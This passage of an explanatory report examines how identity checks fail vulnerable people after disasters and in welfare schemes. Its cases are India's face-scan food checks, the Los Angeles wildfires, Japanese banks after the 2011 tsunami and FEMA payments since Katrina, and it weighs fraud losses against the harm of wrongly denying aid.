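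Ghisi Devi is about 90, bedridden and hard of hearing. Her fingers are too bent for a scanner, and she has no linked phone. She could not follow the face scan's instruction to blink, and the scan failed several times in her dark room before her grandson carried her into the courtyard, where there was enough sunlight for a match. Everyone present could see that she was alive, and a postman with an ink pad could have recorded that in a minute.

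Face checks have also spread to India's nutrition programme for mothers and young children, which has 47.3 million eligible beneficiaries. Since July 2025, beneficiaries have had to pass a face check before taking food home from local childcare centres. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, reports that 27.9 million had received food after a face check by the end of 2025. That is 59% of those eligible, although the article gives 52.7%. The article also overstates the problem by describing the rest as locked out, since some centres in Jharkhand had had no food to distribute for two months. The ministry has not published how many people failed the face check or how much fraud it prevented.

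A 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand failed the identity check because she no longer looked like her Aadhaar photograph, taken eight years earlier. She could not receive a password either, because the phone linked to her number was with her husband on a building site in Delhi. The centre removed her from its list ten weeks after she gave birth, although she was still entitled to the food.

In February 2026 the ministry allowed pregnant and nursing women to register with another document, such as a voter card or bank passbook, if a supervisor approves it. This helps women with faulty Aadhaar records, but according to Rizwan they still have to pass a face check. In April a union of the workers who run the centres in Karnataka challenged the compulsory checks at the state's High Court, which asked the government to respond (James, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Seeks State's Stand On Anganwadi Workers'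 Plea*).

Some workers spend their own money to get women verified. One in Jharkhand, who earns 10,500 rupees a month, spends nearly 1,000 of it taking women to an office 12 kilometres away where the phone signal is strong enough. Other workers say supervisors told them to drop women who repeatedly failed verification, so that the dashboard would show 100% completion.

Shyamla Devi, who has worked at a centre in Jharkhand since 2007, had to remove at least four children because their mothers failed the checks. The children still come, and she feeds them by stretching the food she receives for the others. In a message quoted by Rizwan, a supervisor warned workers that future supplies for children aged three to six would depend on how many had passed the face check. If so, each child she feeds without a match will leave less for the rest, much as ration dealers lost part of their next delivery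 for each unrecorded sack.

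## Disasters that destroy documents and devices together

A voter card or bank passbook can be used in place of a faulty Aadhaar record, but a fire or flood may destroy those papers along with the phone. Most recovery methods depend on someone who has lost one document or device still having the others.

### One household after a fire

Imagine a woman in the hills above Los Angeles who has prepared for a lockout better than most people. She keeps a spare security key in her desk and printed backup codes in a folder with her passport and birth certificate. Her neighbour across the street is her recovery contact and holds a copy of the codes. Each of these protects her against an ordinary loss, such as a stolen bag or a broken phone. One night a wildfire forces everyone out within ten minutes. By morning it has destroyed both houses and all her backups, because she kept them within fifty metres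 of each other.

At the shelter her son still has his phone, but he has no signal because the nearest masts have no power. When the network returns, text-message codes will still go to her number, but her phone is in the ruins. The phone company can move the number to a new SIM card once a shop reopens, but staff will probably want photo identification. The neighbour is safe in a different shelter, without a phone or the envelope. The bank branch and the library are closed. Her synchronised passkeys survived, but she has to log in to her cloud account to get them. The saved codes that the federal standard provides for have burned, and so have the documents she would usually need to repeat identity proofing.

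She also has to solve these problems in a particular order. She needs photo identification to get her phone number back, the number to open her email, and her email to follow her claim for disaster aid.

A long list of backups can be misleading if one fire could destroy them all. As a rough calculation, suppose someone keeps five backups at home, each with a 5% chance of failing in any one year. If the failures were independent, all five would fail in the same year about once in 3.2 million years. But if a fire that destroys all of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the owner can expect to lose everything about once in 1,000 years, and a sixth backup in the house would make no difference. A backup in another town, with the same 5% chance of failing, would reduce the risk to about once in 20,000 years. Wallet owners make the same mistake when they rely on guardians who live together.

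### Replacing papers after the Los Angeles fires

The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 destroyed important documents for thousands of people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lose your essential documents in the L.A. fires?* (2025). The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Replacing Lost Documents After the Los Angeles County Wildfires* (2025) told survivors to start at one of the agency's recovery centres, where they could replace a driving licence, a Social Security card, a passport and property deeds. For people with no documents at all, Granda's *Wildfire victims whose important documents were destroyed can replace them. Here's how* (2025) recommended going first to the county registrar, who keeps the birth records.

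These offices could help because their records predated the fire and were stored elsewhere. The motor vehicle department should already have a driver's photograph and can compare it with the person at the counter. A new licence would then let the woman in the example get her phone number back, which she could use to recover her email.

*Replace Documents & Mail Forwarding*, a guide from the charity Imagine LA, says that a replacement licence cost $36 online but was free for people who went to an office and said they had lost theirs in the fire. There seem to be no published figures on how long survivors waited for new papers, or on how many lost access to their email and other accounts.

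### Japanese banks in March 2011

An earthquake and tsunami devastated north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. Many depositors there lost their bank passbooks and their hanko, the personal seals they used in place of signatures. *Statement by Shozaburo Jimi, Minister for Financial Services* (Jimi, 2011) recounts that the minister and the governor of the Bank of Japan made a joint request to financial institutions that same day.

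According to Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, banks at the time let depositors who still had identity documents withdraw money without a passbook or seal. Depositors who had lost those documents too gave their name, address and other personal details, and the bank paid if the details matched its records. Relatives of people who had died or were missing could also withdraw money if they brought certain documents.

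Evacuees were often far from their own bank. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by Shozaburo Jimi, Minister for Financial Services* (2011) records that some banks had already begun paying disaster victims who held accounts at other banks. By 5 April the Japanese Bankers Association had decided on a similar arrangement for depositors of five banks in the disaster zone. Toho Bank in Fukushima and Joyo Bank in Ibaraki had made their own agreements with banks where evacuees had gone.

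Matching personal details is knowledge-based verification, the method that let an impostor into the Co-op. It was probably safer here, because an impostor at a bank counter risked being recognised, had to pick a victim with money in the account, and could take no more than the balance. Relatives and neighbours were a bigger danger, because they knew the answers and might also know that the depositor was dead.

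The regulator's notices set no maximum withdrawal, so each bank apparently chose its own limit. The notices also give no fraud figures, and there seems to be no public count of how many people withdrew money this way. The lack of fraud figures is only weak evidence that fraud was rare, since depositors who had drowned could not report false withdrawals from their accounts.

The authorities made the same request after later disasters, so they were evidently satisfied with it. When a typhoon struck in 2019, they asked banks in 13 prefectures to adapt identity checks to victims' circumstances and accept a thumbprint where there was no registered seal, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Information on Typhoon No.19 in 2019 (Hagibis)* (2019). A bank cannot use a thumbprint to identify a customer at the counter if it has never recorded hers, but an impostor has to leave a print that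 police could later trace. The agency now makes similar requests as standing policy in serious disasters, as its *Support for Victims in the Event of a Disaster, etc* explains.

Flexible staff can't help customers get money if the bank's systems fail. Six days after the earthquake, Mizuho Bank's cash machines failed across the country, according to Reuters' *All ATM machines of Mizuho Banks stop operation temporarily throughout the country* (2011). Money Forward's *Financial Preparedness for Disasters* (2024), a Japanese finance company's checklist, recommends keeping 1,000-yen notes and coins at home for shops that have no change. People can spend cash without recovering an account, but a fire that destroys a passport can destroy cash too.

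### Emergency payments after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita

FEMA had no account records to check when Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005. It sent people $2,000 each for food, shelter and clothing, often before confirming who they were or whether the homes they reported as damaged existed. By mid-February 2006 it had made 2.6 million payments for the two storms, worth $6.3 billion. About $2.3 billion of that went to these $2,000 payments, and most of the rest was for rent, repairs and lost belongings.

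*Hurricanes Katrina and Rita Disaster Relief* (Kutz and Ryan, 2006) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined a random sample of 250 relief payments. Auditors set aside three that recipients had already returned. They checked the other 247 by visiting addresses, searching public and Social Security records, and interviewing neighbours and postal officials, and 39 failed. The GAO estimated from this that about 16% of all payments, worth $1.0 billion, were "improper and potentially fraudulent". The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval ran from $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion.

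| Why the payment failed | Number |
|---|---|
| The damaged address was not the applicant's main home (at three of these, the address did not exist) | 26 |
| Someone had already applied with the same details | 12 |
| The Social Security number was invalid or belonged to someone else | 2 |

A check that only matched names with Social Security numbers would have caught about 5% of the bad payments. Most of the rest went to people who had not lived where they claimed, or whose details matched an earlier application. One payment failed for two reasons. But some applicants stole or invented identities on a large scale, including one who used 13 Social Security numbers to collect about $139,000.

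The estimate covers errors as well as fraud. But the auditors did not check for exaggerated damage or for losses that insurance had already covered, so the true total could be higher.

Of the 39 failures, 17 were fast payments and 22 were later payments, for which FEMA told the auditors that it had stricter requirements, including proof that applicants had lived in the damaged home. An undercover application shows how weak that proof could be. GAO investigators claimed to live at a Louisiana address that was an empty lot. FEMA confirmed the claimed damage from maps without a visit, but could not confirm that the applicant lived there, so the investigators sent a fake driving licence. FEMA accepted it and paid $2,358 in rent. It sent a second rent payment even after an inspector from another agency reported that the property did not exist.

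GAO recommended that FEMA verify the identity of everyone who applied by internet or telephone and give applicants clear instructions on what information to provide. In December 2006 GAO reported that FEMA had also paid $17 million in rental assistance to people it was already housing, a problem that better identity checks could not have fixed.

FEMA introduced new controls. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, auditors judged $39 million, or 2.7% of the aid, to be at risk of being improper or fraudulent, compared with 10% to 22% for Katrina and Rita. GAO's *Hurricane Sandy* (2014) credits the new controls but found continuing weaknesses in how FEMA checked Social Security numbers. The storms differed, so the controls may not explain the whole improvement. FEMA decided to tighten its checks after false claims and a fake licence made in 2005, and AI played no part in that decision.

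### How FEMA checks identity now

FEMA's *Individuals and Households Program Eligibility* (2023), a chapter of its policy guide, sets out the procedure. FEMA has since amended the guide, most recently in July 2025, so details may have changed.

1. Software searches public records for the applicant's name and Social Security number.
2. The applicant answers questions based on her credit file or public records.
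3. If the search finds no match or she answers wrongly, FEMA may ask for a document, such as a passport, a military identity card, or a Social Security card together with government photo identification.
4. An applicant who fails the questions cannot get the fastest forms of aid until she sends a document or an inspector has visited.

The questions FEMA asks to verify an applicant's identity resemble those the Social Security Administration considers too easy for criminals to answer. The documents FEMA accepts as proof of identity are the ones most likely to have burned. It does not accept sworn statements of identity from the applicant or anyone else, so a neighbour cannot vouch for who she is. It is more flexible about where she lived, which a police chief, mayor or postmaster can confirm in writing.

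People with inconsistent or incomplete records have the most trouble with the software. OPB (2021), Oregon's public broadcaster, found that it often rejected people within hours. Those at risk included people living in a garage or spare room, owners of mobile homes whose titles had never been formally transferred to them, and people whose two surnames are hyphenated in only some records. KPBS (2021) reports that Maria Ladesma Gonzalez, who lost her mobile home in an Oregon wildfire, repeatedly sent documents to FEMA. She and her daughter now rent two rooms from a friend.

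More recently, WIRED reported that FEMA made an email address compulsory on 12 August 2025, which affects people who have none or have lost access to theirs. An internal document linked the rule to a presidential order to end paper payments, so the motive was modernisation rather than preventing impersonation. One worker saw a colleague turn away a survivor who had no email address and write down instructions for opening a Hotmail account. FEMA's letters then arrive in an online account that requires further checks to access. The woman in the shelter could open a new mailbox on a borrowed phone, but she would have to remember its password and probably prove her identity again if she lost it.

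### How many people fail, and how they appeal

FEMA does not appear to publish how many applicants fail the identity check, and refusal rates are a poor substitute. An NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2021) reports that FEMA did not approve about 70% of claims after Oregon's 2020 fires and 86% of claims in California. Those figures include people with insurance or little damage, and NPR could not find out how many applicants FEMA had suspected of fraud.

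GAO's *Disaster Assistance* provides the best available upper limit on refusals for failed identity checks. It analysed 4.4 million applications from 2016 to 2018 that FEMA had referred for this aid. The three most common reasons for refusal were insufficient damage (36% of applicants), missing evidence of losses (15%) and no contact with the inspector (7%). Failed identity checks are not among them, so they probably affected no more than 7%, which could still be as many as 308,000 applicants over three years. This figure leaves out anyone who gave up before FEMA referred the application, and some people without papers may be counted under missing evidence.

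Applicants have 60 days to appeal, and FEMA has 90 days to respond. Only 3.5% of applicants appealed between 2016 and 2018, and about 30% of those won. Homeowners won 33% of the time and renters 19%. People who appeal probably have stronger cases, so fewer than 30% of all refusals were probably mistakes. Still, such a high success rate suggests that many people with good claims never appealed.

One reason may be FEMA's letters. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, published in April 2026, describes letters to hurricane survivors in 2024 that began with "assistance not approved" in bold, gave the status as "no decision", and then asked for insurance documents. Some survivors took this as a final refusal. FEMA has since rewritten the letters several times and says it has simplified appeals. Even so, three months after the July 2025 floods in Kerr County, Texas, FEMA had refused 775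 applications there, largely because people had not responded or had withdrawn (Texas Tribune, 2025).

After the Los Angeles fires, some survivors who applied for aid found that an impostor had already applied in their name (Los Angeles Times, *They lost everything in the Palisades fire. Then, someone stole their identities*, 2025). They had to contact FEMA and provide identification, and the agency then had 30 days to review the case. A check that wrongly accepted an impostor therefore delayed aid to the real survivor, who then needed the papers lost in the fire to prove their identity.

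By the end of September 2025, FEMA had helped 35,027 of the 274,663 people who applied after the fires, or 13%. It approved 26% of applicants for disasters between 2018 and late 2021, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance* (2022). Insurance, minor damage and false claims could each explain part of the low figure, and nobody has published how much failed identity checks contributed.

### What still works when fakes are cheap

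Small payments limit the harm from a wrong decision. Between 2016 and 2018, FEMA paid $500 each to over 925,000 applicants with urgent needs who had left their homes and passed the identity check. Approval took an average of 1.7 days, compared with 37 days for other first payments. The payments totaled about $463 million. If 16% of that money had been paid improperly, as after Katrina, the loss would have been $74 million, a quarter of the loss from $2,000 payments at the same rate. FEMA says it has since introduced another early payment for essentials such as food, water and baby formula.

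A cap limits the loss on each claim but not the number of claims, and AI could fill in thousands of forms and produce a plausible licence for each. FEMA therefore also needs to limit the number of payments. Allowing one payment per damaged home, checked against a list of addresses from before the disaster, would make the total hard to inflate, but an impostor who applied first could block the family who lived there. If a second claim arrives for the same home, a member of staff should meet the claimant. FEMA should pay both claims if it can't settle the matter quickly, because an extra $500 payment does less harm than leaving a family without food.

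Later checks also remain useful if someone visits the property. Photographs of a ruined kitchen are easy to fake, but a visitor can see whether the lot is empty. FEMA's mistake in Louisiana was to rely on maps. The inspector also has to arrive before the money is gone, since some applicants after Katrina took the first payment and withdrew before anyone could inspect. Prosecution is slow. A Hawaii man who made false claims over both the Lahaina fire of August 2023 and the California fires was sentenced in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Man Sentenced Over False FEMA Claims for Lahaina, California Wildfires* (2026).

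The value of old records depends on how staff use them. A clerk who compares someone's face in person with a licence photograph taken years ago is hard to deceive with AI. Questions from a credit file are easy to beat even without AI, and an uploaded selfie is somewhere in between. FEMA also starts with less information than a Japanese bank did. One of its officials told the television station KOAA that the agency meets people only after the disaster: "We don't know them before that." FEMA could use the knowledge of offices that already know these people, as its recovery centres in Los Angeles did for lost papers.

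Staff in shelters are the strongest defence against remote fakes, and they can also help people who have no phone. Their help matters when the helpline fails. After the Texas floods, up to 84% of a day's calls went unanswered. In June 2025, however, FEMA ended door-to-door visits, saying its outreach teams had produced less than 2% of registrations. Those teams had still registered over 52,000 people after four recent disasters, and state officials told GAO that the visits helped older, disabled and rural people who could not reach a centre.

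The teams now work at fixed sites such as libraries and fire stations. One advantage is that disaster victims can trust a desk in a shelter more easily than a stranger at the door. Symonds (2026) reports in *FEMA warns Michigan residents applying for disaster relief of scam risks* that scammers also approach victims in person to steal their details. CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* describes a proposal for FEMA that would shift more of the burden to state and local agencies, so states may have to supply more of these staff themselves.

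The people who know a survivor best may be in a nearby shelter. The neighbour in the example has lost the envelope and her phone, but she could identify the woman in person at the aid desk, and staff could check both of them against old licence photographs. A criminal far away would find that hard to fake. Under its published guide, FEMA would accept a postmaster's letter about where the woman lived, but not the neighbour's word on who she is.
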